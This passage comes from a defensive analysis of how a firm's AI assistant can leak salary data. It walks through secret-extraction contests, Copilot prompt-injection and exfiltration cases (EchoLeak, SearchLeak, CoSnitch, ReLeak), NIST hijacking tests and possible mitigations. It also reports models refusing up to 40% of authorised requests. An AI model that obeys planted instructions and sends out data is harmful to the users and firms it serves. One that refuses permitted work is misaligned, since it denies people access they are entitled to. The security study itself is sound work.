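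Chen and colleagues began each conversation with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash by telling it to respect group boundaries. Across all 208 scenarios, this instruction reduced the disclosure rate from 83% to 59% in one program, OpenClaw, but the rate stayed at 96% in the other, Hermes. In some OpenClaw refusals, the model repeated protected details while declining to share them. In Hermes, its early refusals sometimes seemed to weaken when the user asked again.

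Agents also handled changes in permissions badly. They disclosed protected information 47% of the time when someone had just left a group and 52% of the time after a demotion, even though they had received a trusted notice of the change. These figures cover all of CoSec's attack types. In one scenario, a former member insists that the data's owner approved the request earlier. The firm's analyst might make the same kind of claim after moving out of HR. A live permission check would apply the new permissions.

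### Contests to extract a secret

People have been getting models to reveal secrets for fun since at least 2023. In Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera, players try to extract a password from a model, and each level has a different defence. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) used the game as an experiment. Over about five weeks in late 2024, 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. One level searched the conversation for forbidden text, one used a second model call to judge each exchange, and one used a long secrecy instruction. The last level combined all three.

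Everyone who reached the last level had already beaten the three defences separately, but only 2.9% to 6.4% of them beat the combination, depending on the model's task. This is good evidence for combining defences, though some players may have quit out of boredom rather than because they were stuck. The defences also caught different attacks. When Pfister and colleagues sent players' final prompts to all three, only 14.5% failed against every one. A second filter can therefore add protection if it works differently from the first.

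*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando et al., 2024) describes a contest in which teams protected a six-character secret in GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 with a prompt, an ordinary text filter and a second model acting as a filter. The organisers accepted only defences that left the model useful for other questions. Other teams then attacked the 44 accepted defences in 137,063 conversations. The attacks succeeded in only 4% of the conversations, but every defence failed at least once.

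The three winning teams all put decoy secrets in the prompt, but attackers learned to recognise and discard them. Attackers got past filters that searched for the secret by having the model present it in a different form, and past secrecy instructions by asking for it indirectly. A defender can add each new form to the filter, but only after somebody has thought of it. Successful conversations were also more likely to contain more than one message from the attacker (about 32%, compared with about 18% of failed ones).

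Those models are all old now, but newer ones still have the problem. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tried to extract a random 16-character code from 363 models available through one online service. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, obtained the code from 296 of them, or about 82%. Another 50 had still not revealed the code when the study ended, and the researchers discarded the other 17. More than half of the successes involved switching from English to another language, most often French.

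The risk is lower than this result suggests for a firm that chooses its model carefully. The models tested included cheap ones and others tuned for role-play, and their only protection was an instruction, without a filter. A model failed if even one attempt succeeded, however many were made. The code was also a meaningless random string, and a model might protect a colleague's salary more or less carefully. Serpa and colleagues still advise developers to keep secrets out of the prompt and to enforce important rules with deterministic checks outside the model.

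### What persistence adds

The SaTML competition shows how a defence can stop 96% of conversations and still lose. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
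| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a model is ten times as reliable, users can make ten times as many attempts before the risk of a failure reaches the same level. To keep that risk to 1% over 100 attempts, the firm needs a failure rate of about one in 10,000, which none of these benchmarks is large enough to measure.

Real attempts aren't independent. The competition had 1,800 pairings of a contestant and a defence, with an average of 76 conversations each. If every conversation had an independent 4% chance of success, about 95% of attackers with 76 conversations would succeed, but attackers succeeded in only 747 pairings (42%). Part of the difference is due to attackers who gave up after a few conversations. Others presumably never found the weak point, while those who did could use it repeatedly.

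The gains from pushing within a single conversation may run out quickly. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) had AI attackers try to persuade models to write essays against the scientific consensus. The attackers had succeeded in 6% of conversations after one turn, 22% after two and 26% after three. Two more turns added about two percentage points. A second independent attempt at 6% would have brought the total to about 12%, so the second message did better than a fresh start and the later ones did much worse. These results may not carry over to requests for salary data, but they suggest that the analyst would gain more from starting a new conversation than from sending a tenth reply in the old one.

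The formula can also understate the danger, because one successful attempt by anyone is enough to leak a secret. If each of the firm's 50 employees makes five independent attempts, each with the same 1% chance of success, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 250 attempts succeeds, even though no single employee would look especially persistent.

### Rate limits, lockouts and logs

A rate limit slows this down but doesn't stop it. With 20 questions a day and a 1% chance of success on each, the analyst has an 18% chance of succeeding on the first day and a 63% chance by the end of the fifth. The delay is useful mainly if someone reads the logs in the meantime. A much lower limit would delay the analyst longer, but it would also hinder everyone who uses the assistant for ordinary work.

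Lockouts can stop more attacks. Pfister and colleagues calculated that closing a session after three flagged messages would have blocked 75% of the Gandalf attacks that no single defence had caught, because the players had triggered flags before sending the winning message. The rule would also have closed some harmless sessions, and they recommend weighing blocked attacks against wrongly closed sessions when choosing the number of flags.

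A lockout depends on noticing the failed attempts. Suppose each message succeeds with probability p and raises an alarm with probability q, and otherwise passes without comment. The chance that the analyst succeeds before the third alarm is

1 − (q / (p + q))³.

With p at 1% and q at 50%, the chance of a leak before lockout is about 6%, however long the analyst keeps trying. If the analyst words the messages so innocently that only 5% of them raise an alarm, the chance rises to 42%. The protection depends almost entirely on q, so a firm that relies on lockouts should measure how many failed attempts its filter flags as well as how many leaks it stops. It should also count alarms per person, not per session, or the analyst can reset the count by opening a new window.

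Refusals by the model would be a poor basis for suspending users. In SUDOBENCH, 37% of authorised requests failed. If all of those failures were refusals, an HR manager making only legitimate requests would be refused three times in about eight requests, and a firm that suspended users after three refusals would suspend the manager.

Logs let the firm find out that the analyst read a salary and which control failed, but they can't undo the disclosure. They may also deter employees who know that the firm keeps them. A useful entry records the verified user, the restricted files in the model's input and the answer. The log soon contains much of the restricted data itself, so it needs an access list at least as strict as those of the files it describes.

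### Better models and the cost of refusing

Supporters of letting the model decide can fairly reply that models keep improving. None of these tests can show how the best models of December 2026 would perform, but Muses-Bench includes older and newer models from several families, which allows a rough comparison.

| Older and newer model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.7%, then 88.8% | 69.5%, then 85.1% |
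| Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.3%, then 91.1% | 97.5%, then 84.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, then Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.7%, then 97.6% | 90.6%, then 74.8% |
| GPT-5.1, then GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.6%, then 99.9% | 60.3%, then 60.4% |
| DeepSeek R1, then DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.7%, then 94.9% | 90.1%, then 78.2% |
| GLM-4.5 Air, then GLM-5.3 | 89.1%, then 98.1% | 88.3%, then 92.9% |

Privacy improved in all six model families, but in three of them the newer model also served fewer authorised users, so some of the improvement seems to reflect greater reluctance to answer anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing but failed about 40% of legitimate requests. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, scoring 98.1% for privacy and 92.9% for utility, though its predecessor in the table is a lighter model, which makes its improvement look larger.

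An HR manager whose assistant refuses four in ten requests will probably stop using it and open the files directly, or ask IT for an exemption. Either way, the firm loses the benefit of the assistant or the guardrail it paid for. The refusals also don't protect the data, because the manager was already entitled to see it.

Greater capability may also make models more likely to leak secrets indirectly. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number to protect. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then set them harmless tasks and trained a small model to guess the secret from the answers. It recovered every two-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit numbers from Opus. A model told to protect a number probably avoids its digits elsewhere,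 which leaves a pattern in its answers. More capable models generally leaked more, perhaps because they follow the secrecy instruction more closely.

Rewording the instruction doesn't reliably prevent leaks. For Opus, replacing a one-line instruction with a detailed policy raised the share of digits recovered from 5% to 64%. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) reports that telling the much smaller Qwen3-8B not to let a password affect its other answers helped somewhat. An observer choosing among five possibilities was right 79% of the time before that change and 44% to 60% of the time after it, depending on the wording. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

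The analyst is unlikely to go to this much trouble for a colleague's salary. The attacker has to know how long the number is and collect thousands of sample answers from the same model beforehand. In the tests by Fairoze and colleagues, the instructions also had to identify a particular value as secret. But an output filter that checks the answers would not flag them.

Checking permissions before the model runs might also reduce unnecessary refusals. In Muses-Bench, GPT-5.2 fulfilled authorised users' requests 60% of the time in shared conversations and 99.5% of the time in one-to-one conversations. The firm could give each employee a separate session, load only files that the person may read, and tell the model that the user is entitled to everything in its input, so the model would not have to decide who may see what. Some unnecessary refusals would presumably remain. In SUDOBENCH, models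 failed 39% of authorised requests even without instructions to check permissions, and some might still refuse when the words "HR data" appear.

This arrangement doesn't work for the hiring plan, because the analyst is allowed to see only part of it. If the model reads the plan on the analyst's behalf, it has to withhold the two names in every conversation any employee starts. Someone in HR could instead spend ten minutes moving the dismissals into a separate file.

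## Whether hidden instructions defeat the permission check

An outsider's hidden instruction can reach the salary file even when access-aware retrieval works perfectly. When the HR manager asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the search returns the outsider's email containing the instruction, because it is in the manager's own mailbox. If the model follows the instruction, it searches for the salary file under the manager's identity, and the permission check correctly passes because the manager is allowed to read that file. The log shows an HR manager reading an HR file. The salaries can then leave the firm only if the assistant has a way to send data out.

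The outsider doesn't have to break the permission check, because the assistant acts with the victim's access rights. The check still limits the damage to what the victim may read, but that always includes the victim's own mailbox, which may hold password reset links, security codes and private correspondence. Correcting the firm's file permissions wouldn't protect the mailbox.

Security researchers have demonstrated this several times on Microsoft's Copilot assistants. The four cases below all come from researchers at companies that sell security products. Their accounts help explain how the attacks worked, but the researchers have an interest in making customers worry.

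### EchoLeak, June 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, can search a user's mail, chats and files. Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Copilot in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, but published nothing until June, after the flaw was fixed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). They called the attack EchoLeak. It is "zero-click", which means the victim doesn't have to open a message or follow a link.

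The attack began with an ordinary email. Microsoft had defences against indirect prompt injection, which it calls cross-prompt injection, but the email's formatting bypassed them. Aim described the result as an "LLM scope violation", in which someone manipulates a model into leaking information from outside its intended context.

EchoLeak sent the data out in a web address. Willison (2025) had already seen attacks of this type in about a dozen products. They usually required the victim to click a link, but EchoLeak did not. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack exploited design flaws typical of retrieval-based assistants, so there was little reason to think the problem was limited to Microsoft.

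Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the official vulnerability record, lists exploitation as "none".

### SearchLeak, June 2026

SearchLeak also affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, but the attacker's instruction arrived in a link instead of an email. Copilot's search page accepts a query in its web address. Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* that Copilot treated this query as instructions, so anyone who could get an employee to click a prepared link could give Copilot orders in that employee's session. Because the link led to a real Microsoft site, ordinary anti-phishing tools had no reason to block it.

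Two more controls had to fail before any data could leave. Microsoft's software made web code in the model's output harmless by converting it to plain text, but only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, and before the conversion ran, it requested an image from an address containing the stolen data, which sent the data to the attacker's server. Filters that remove forbidden text after it appears on screen have the same weakness, because a reader can see the text before it is removed.

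The browser could also load images only from a list of approved sites, which included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, but not the attacker's site. Bing has a service that fetches an image from any address it receives, so the browser sent its request to Bing, which passed the data on to the attacker's site. A list of approved sites gives little protection if one of them forwards requests to sites that aren't on the list.

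Taler, who works for Varonis, the company that found the flaw, says an attacker could have taken emails, meeting notes, security codes and salary information. The attacker would have had the same access as the victim. Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw critical and records no exploitation. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw by then, and customers did not need to install anything.

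Taler recommends sanitising the model's output when the browser displays it, and reviewing every approved site that fetches web addresses on request. Both are ordinary web security measures that don't depend on the model detecting an attack.

### CoSnitch, August 2026

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant listed as "Copilot Web" in Microsoft's advisory. The attack isn't evidence about the permission checks in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is a different product. It matters to a firm mainly if staff connect a personal assistant to accounts that hold work data.

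This attack also began with a link. A link could normally fill in a request, but the user had to press Enter to run it. An undocumented setting skipped that step, so the request ran as soon as the page loaded. The request could then make Copilot search any accounts the user had connected, such as Gmail or Google Drive. Because Copilot could fetch and summarise web pages, the model could send the data out by writing it into the address it fetched.

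Varonis researchers found the undocumented setting by asking Copilot why a request couldn't run by itself, then basing their next question on each refusal. Copilot's explanations of the protections revealed the setting, so a refusal that explains how a control works can help an attacker as much as a successful answer.

The same research found a slower attack. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions, Copilot could save those instructions in its memory, where they would affect every later conversation until the user deleted them. Changing a password or logging out did not stop this.

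Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed them on its servers by 18 August 2026. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Microsoft hasn't explained how it fixed them. Neither company knows of anyone exploiting the flaws.

### ReLeak, December 2026

On 3 December, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under that name. The attacks again used email as the way in. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which sells AI security products. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, says the same team exposed EchoLeak and quotes the researchers' view that "too little progress has been made" since.

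The hostile email could sit unread in the inbox. If the user asked Copilot a legitimate question and the search retrieved that email, Copilot followed the instructions in it. The attacks got past Microsoft's defences against prompt injection, as EchoLeak had.

One attack then sent the data out in the address of an image, another in a link to a saved file, and the last through code that Copilot ran. Microsoft's documentation described the environment for running code as sealed off from the internet, but it wasn't, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft closed these routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Cato knows of no attackers who used them.

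Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) adds that the image request went through Bing. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by 4 June, so a second way to send data out through Bing either survived that fix or appeared afterwards. It remained open until at least 17 September.

| Case | How the instruction got in | Controls that failed | How the data left | Repair | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email | Injection defences | A web address written by the model | On Microsoft's servers, by June 2025 | None |
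| SearchLeak | A link the victim clicked | Separation of search text from instructions; late clean-up of output; list of approved sites | An image request relayed by Bing | On Microsoft's servers, by 4 June 2026 | None |
| CoSnitch (consumer product) | A link the victim clicked; for the memory attack, a web page | The need to press Enter; separation of page text from instructions | Copilot's own web page fetching | On Microsoft's servers, by 18 August 2026 | None |
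| ReLeak | An unread email | Injection defences; the sealed environment for code | An image address, a link to a saved file, or code | In stages, 17 September to 15 November 2026 | None |

### How much the incidents prove

The four cases prove that an outsider could get data out of a widely used commercial assistant while its permission checks worked. They don't show how often anyone has done it. Microsoft runs the service and could search its records for a known attack, so its "No" under exploitation is some evidence that no attack occurred, although Microsoft would also prefer that answer. Varonis argues that CoSnitch's requests looked exactly like Copilot's normal web traffic. If that is right, a customer's own monitoring would probably have missed them, so a customer's failure to notice an attack is weak evidence that none happened.

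On CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10 for software flaws, EchoLeak scored 9.3, CoSnitch 8.8 and SearchLeak 6.5. The Next Web attributes SearchLeak's lower score to the click it required. CoSnitch also needed a click, but Microsoft judged that it could seriously harm the accuracy and availability of data as well. All three have the highest possible rating for loss of confidentiality. For a firm mainly worried about its salary file, that rating matters more than SearchLeak's moderate overall score.

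Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another series of flaws in Microsoft's consumer and business assistants, which have also been repaired. They let attackers plant instructions in an assistant's memory and send data out through web previews. Varonis found an earlier one-click attack on Copilot Personal, called Reprompt, and has since reported one on an Atlassian assistant.

Fixes made on the supplier's servers reach every customer at once, which is an advantage over software that each customer has to update, but customers can't speed them up. Microsoft took about five months each to fix EchoLeak and Reprompt, and about eight to fix CoSnitch. Until a fix arrives, a customer's only protection is what it has set up itself, such as limits on which accounts and files the assistant can access.

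### NIST's agent-hijacking test

Incidents can't show how often attacks succeed, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. Measuring that requires running the same attacks many times under controlled conditions. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did this in January 2025, and *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports the results. Agent hijacking is NIST's term for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take a harmful action.

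The centre tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, the benchmark on which researchers later tested CaMeL and FIDES. In each scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task and comes across data containing an attack. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

This version of the model resisted the benchmark's existing attacks much better than the previous version did. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random sample of the simulated office tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks outside that sample.

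Both figures describe the same model, and only the attack changed. A firm relying on the 11% figure would have correctly concluded that the new model resisted old attacks better, but it would have badly underestimated the risk from an attacker who had studied the model. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack settings, so an outsider may not need to know much about the firm's systems.

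NIST looked separately at five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a multi-step attack that sent out the user's five largest files, deleted them and demanded a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely between tasks, and the rate for file theft was low. NIST warns against being too reassured by that low rate, since a rare theft of all a user's largest files can do more harm than frequent harmless emails.

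The centre then tried each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly every attack would have worked at least once. Some attacks evidently work nearly every time and others almost never, so repeating them adds little. The gain comes from the attacks in between, which a firm may record as failures if it tests each one only once.

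The test is nearly two years old and used a model that is now outdated, so its percentages are a poor guide to current models. Its comparison between old and new attacks is still useful, because any fixed benchmark has the same problem once developers know its contents.

### Adaptive attackers and public contests

Researchers usually test a new defence against existing attacks before publishing it. An adaptive attacker can then study the published design and change the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. A low attack success rate in the paper that introduces a defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence works, unless the researchers also made a serious effort to break it.

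Public contests bring in far more attackers than a single research team can. In one hosted by the security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

That result is less alarming than it sounds, because the contest averaged about 19,000 attempts per model and a single failure was enough to count a model as broken. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and the more capable ones weren't always safer. So a firm gains some protection by choosing a model that resists injection well, but it can't identify one from general benchmark scores.

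In the contest, some families of attack worked on many models and in many kinds of task, possibly because the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true.

Defences that depend on noticing failed attempts work less well against hidden instructions. An analyst who argues with the assistant leaves refusals in the firm's logs, but an outsider can practise on another account or a stronger model and send the firm only the version that worked. This practice is also getting easier. According to Nexo Causal, Cato used AI agents to look for weaknesses in Copilot and refine the ReLeak attacks.

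Developers sometimes publish injection rates for their own models in system cards, the documents that accompany a release. A buyer should check whether the testers adapted their attacks to that model, how many attempts they allowed, and whether they tested the model alone or the whole product with its tools and filters. If two cards differ on these points, their rates can't be compared, even if both are 1%.

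### Why the rates differ

Fixed tests, adaptive tests and incidents measure different parts of the same chain. For the outsider to obtain the salaries, the assistant has to retrieve the hostile email, the model has to follow it, and an exit has to be open. The chance of a leak on any one request is roughly

r × f × e,

where r is the chance that the search retrieves the email, f is the chance that the model follows the instruction once it has read it, and e is the chance that the data gets out.

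Most benchmarks measure f, or f and e together in a simulated office where sending an email always works. They put the attack where the agent will find it, so r is close to 1. An incident such as ReLeak involves the complete product, with every filter and network rule in place, but it shows only that all three numbers can be above zero at the same time.

Suppose the email turns up in 5% of the HR manager's requests and the model has a way to send data out. If the model follows hidden instructions 11% of the time, as in NIST's test with the old attacks, the chance of at least one leak over 100 independent requests is 42%. If it follows them 81% of the time, the chance is 98%. A rate of 1% would be a very good result against an adaptive attacker, but the chance of a leak would be about 5%, and the outsider can raise it by writing to all 50 employees. Real requests aren't independent, and an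 email that fails once may fail every time, so these figures are only a guide.

If the exit is closed, however, the chance is zero in every case. Ordinary software can set e, but not the other two numbers. ReLeak shows how hard it can be to find all the exits. But a firm or supplier that finds an open exit can close it and test the repair, which nobody can do for a model's tendency to follow instructions.

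### Training and detectors

A NIST notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes methods organisations already use to secure AI agents. Some are established, such as least privilege and zero trust. Newer ones include an instruction hierarchy, which means training or instructing a model to rank the developer's and user's instructions above anything it finds in a document.

This kind of training reduces the number of successful attacks. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was harder to hijack with known methods, and the large differences between models in the Gray Swan contest suggest that developers can do a lot to make a model more robust. Attacks developed on a weak model are also less likely to work on a more robust one. But a model reads the hierarchy and the hostile email in the same stream of text, and no model in the contest followed its instructions every time.

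Detectors examine incoming text before the model reads it. Their false alarms do less harm than those of output filters, which block answers. If the firm receives 2,000 emails a day from outside and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, the assistant ignores 20 harmless emails, which staff can still read in their ordinary mail program. The firm can therefore set the detector to flag text far more readily than it could an output filter.

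The weakness of detectors is that the attacker chooses the wording. EchoLeak and ReLeak got past Microsoft's defences a year apart, though Microsoft had presumably improved them in between. A detector will catch attacks copied from the internet and most clumsy ones, which may be the majority of what a small firm receives. At best, it will delay a careful outsider. An attacker who can test against both the detector and the model will keep adjusting the email until it gets past both.

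SearchLeak would have been even harder to catch with a detector that scans only mail and documents, because the instruction came in the user's own request. Varonis suggests watching for Copilot links that contain web code or unusual instructions. That is sensible, but attackers could try to evade this check too by changing their wording.

### Separating private data, untrusted text and exits

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. An attack of this type needs all three, so the firm can prevent it by removing any one. The model may still follow the hidden instruction, but it will have no private data to send or no way to send it out.

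The firm could do this by letting each session open either outside email or the salary file, but not both, in line with the advice of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It could go further and offer the HR manager three kinds of session, each missing one of the elements.

| What the session leaves out | What the manager can still do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Any way to send data out | Ask about salaries and outside email together, and read the answer on screen | The answer may mislead the manager, who then sends the data by hand |
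| Untrusted text | Draft and send salary offers from HR's own files | A file that the firm trusts may contain text planted by an outsider or a colleague |
| Private data | Summarise and answer outsiders' email from public material | The reply may be wrong or embarrassing, but it can't contain salaries |

Using separate sessions is the most convincing of the available remedies, because it protects data even if the model follows every hidden instruction. But it is crude. CaMeL and FIDES serve the same purpose more precisely by tracking where data came from, so they allow some tasks that a fixed session would forbid. A small firm could set up separate sessions with much less effort, provided its assistant lets an administrator turn sources and tools on and off.

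The Copilot cases show that such a separation tends to fail, first, because administrators overlook some of the ways data can leave the session. An administrator who turns off the assistant's permission to send email may believe that no data can get out, but the chat window still loads images, the assistant can create links to saved files, and code runs in an environment that turns out to have internet access. The administrator has to close all of these routes, and someone should test the result with a dummy salary file.

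Memory can undermine the separation between sessions. In CoSnitch, an instruction from a web page could be stored in Copilot's memory and take effect in a later conversation. If a manager read outside mail in one session on Monday and opened the salary file in another on Tuesday, an instruction saved from the mail would still be in memory on Tuesday. The firm has to turn memory off, keep a separate memory for each kind of session, or treat everything in memory as untrusted.

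Malicious instructions can also arrive through links. In SearchLeak, the session contained no outside email, but malicious text still got in as part of a request that appeared to come from the user. Software should treat any request that arrives in a link as untrusted and shouldn't run it until the user has seen it and chosen to send it. Copilot Personal was supposed to work this way, but Varonis found a setting that let requests run without the user choosing to send them.

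The biggest drawback is that the assistant becomes less useful. Many people want an assistant to read a customer's email, look up the answer in internal files and write back, which requires all three elements. The firm can reduce the risk by narrowing each element, for example by giving the assistant only the customer's own order history, removing hidden text and images from the email, and allowing replies only to the address on file. An attacker who took over such a session could obtain little beyond what the customer already knows. Varonis similarly advises keeping only the connected accounts that staff actively use.

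The firm can also limit when the model can access restricted files. An HR manager who needs the salary file twice a month could open it in a separate session on those two days, so an attack on any other day would not reach it.

### Human approval

The remaining remedy is to have a person approve risky actions. The Copilot cases provide little evidence of how well this works, because the data never left through a step that required approval. Browsers load images automatically, and users don't expect to confirm a web search. In SearchLeak and CoSnitch, the victim's only decision was to click a link to a real Microsoft site.

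Varonis advises users to read any request that a link fills in before it runs. This protects data only if the software waits for the user's approval, so it wouldn't have helped against CoSnitch. There, the request ran as the page loaded and continued even if the user closed the tab at once. Taler suggests reporting Copilot if it starts searching email unprompted, which may help the firm investigate, but by then the data has probably already leaked.

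Approval requests also have to be rare enough that people read them, so the firm should save them for actions that send restricted data to someone new. Each request should come from ordinary software, not from the model, since a hijacked model could describe a theft as a calendar update. The request should show the recipient's address, the complete message and the files that went into it. The software should refuse to send a message if any part of it is encoded, because the manager can't judge what that part contains.

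A busy manager will sometimes wrongly approve even a well-designed request, especially if the hostile email has already given them a reason to expect it. The firm can require someone in HR to also approve any message that draws on the salary file. The software can block exits that nobody needs, such as images from unknown servers, without asking anyone.

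## Whether file permissions are the right boundary

All of these controls rely on someone having correctly specified who may know what. Access-aware retrieval and most labels get this from file permissions, a trained model from a written policy, and an output filter from a definition of sensitive data. For most files, though, a firm's only record of who may know what is its access control lists, which staff have built up over years of sharing folders. If those lists are wrong, an assistant that follows them perfectly will still tell people things they shouldn't know.

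### Files that too many people can open

In a comic video from December 2026, an employee called Brenda asks Microsoft Copilot to help write her goals for the first quarter. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and advises her to plan for her job ending in February. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) explains why security specialists take the video seriously. Microsoft says Copilot shows people only data they already have permission to view, but public links, company-wide sites and long-neglected group memberships often let employees open files that nobody meant them to see. Microsoft calls this oversharing one of the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot.

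There is little good evidence on how often agents reveal important information to the wrong employees. Michael Bargury of Zenity told John that the company had seen many cases, but he gave no figures, and Zenity sells software for policing agents.

CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that 66% of organisations had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment because it might expose confidential data in SharePoint, and 73% were concerned that AI was already revealing sensitive information internally. CoreView surveyed 279 IT and security decision-makers, 86% of them in the United States. Every organisation had at least 1,000 employees, according to CoreView's fuller account (2026), so the survey is weak evidence about a firm of 50.

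CoreView's press release promotes its product for cleaning up SharePoint permissions. The headline figure also counts a short delay the same as a cancellation. The survey is reasonable evidence that large organisations distrust their own permissions, but it doesn't measure how many files are overshared or how many people have read them.

### Why search by meaning finds them

CoreView points out that these files were exposed before anyone installed Copilot, but most of them were hard to find. Suppose the analyst at the example firm has permission to open 40,000 files and takes 30 seconds to look at each. Checking them all would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks.

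Keyword search is faster, but the analyst has to guess the right words. A search for "redundancies" won't find a plan that mentions only "role reductions", and a file name like "Final V3" doesn't describe the contents. Retrieval by embeddings matches passages by meaning, so it can find the plan whatever its wording, name or folder, even if the user isn't looking for it. When Brenda asked about her goals, the system retrieved a passage about the end of her job because it was highly relevant to them.

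Bargury argues that companies relied on this kind of effort to discourage curious staff, and that it has no such effect on an agent. It never offered much protection against a determined employee who could spend a few evenings on it. The assistant mainly adds to the risk from people who are mildly curious or who find a file by accident, and there are many more of them than determined employees.

The same ability can help the firm find its permission mistakes. Before the launch, an administrator could log in with an ordinary employee's permissions and ask the assistant about pay, dismissals and legal disputes. If a file that should be restricted turns up, its ACL needs correcting.

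### Access reviews and restricted search

In an access review, a folder's owner goes through the list of people who can open it and removes those who no longer need access. This is the best repair for oversharing because it fixes the boundary for every program, including the assistant. But in CoreView's survey, 63% of organisations deferred or limited reviews because they took too long, and 46% struggled to get employees to complete them. An owner faced with 300 names will probably approve most of them without much thought. The firm would do better to start with the folders that its test questions exposed.

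Restricted search is quicker. An administrator limits the assistant to a list of sites that have already been reviewed, and adds more as the reviews progress. The permissions on the other sites don't change, so anyone with a link can still open an overshared file there. The assistant also can't answer questions about anything outside the list. Restricted search is a sensible temporary measure, but if a firm never finishes its reviews, the assistant will have very little content to search.

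### Sensitivity labels and the Copilot failure of early 2026

A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" on a file or email. In Microsoft 365, an organisation can set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing items with a particular label. A file with that label then stays out of Copilot's answers even if its permissions let too many people open it.

In early 2026 this protection failed for some emails. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers first noticed the problem on 21 January. In an advisory of 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot Chat use labelled emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Emails in other folders didn't appear to be affected, and Microsoft has since fixed the error.

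The reports describe a less serious leak than some headlines suggested. The news site DIGIT quotes Microsoft as saying the error gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is plausible, since Copilot was summarising emails for the people who had written them. A notice about the error appeared on a support site for health service staff in England. According to TahawulTech, the health service said that the emails' contents stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information had been exposed.

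The failure still matters to a firm that relies on labels. An outsider who takes control of Copilot through a hidden instruction can make it send out anything it can read, including drafts that the label should have kept from it. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that the Sent folder presumably held whole threads, including other people's messages. Microsoft told the BBC that its data protection policies had "remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with its advisory unless Microsoft meant that the policies were still switched on while Copilot ignored them.

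Labels have limits even when the software works. *Outlook Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential E-mails* quotes what appears to be Microsoft's documentation, saying that content excluded from Copilot in certain Office programs remains available to it elsewhere. An administrator therefore has to check every place where Copilot runs. Someone also has to label the files, and people who share a folder carelessly may be just as careless about labels. A rule that keeps Copilot away from all confidential files would stop the HR manager from using it on HR's own work.

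### One person's pay from two averages

Suppose the firm has corrected every permission. The analyst can't open the salary file but may see the average pay of each team, which the firm publishes for budgeting. In May the four engineers earn £52,000 on average. A fifth engineer joins in June, and the average rises to £54,000. If nobody else's pay has changed, the new engineer earns

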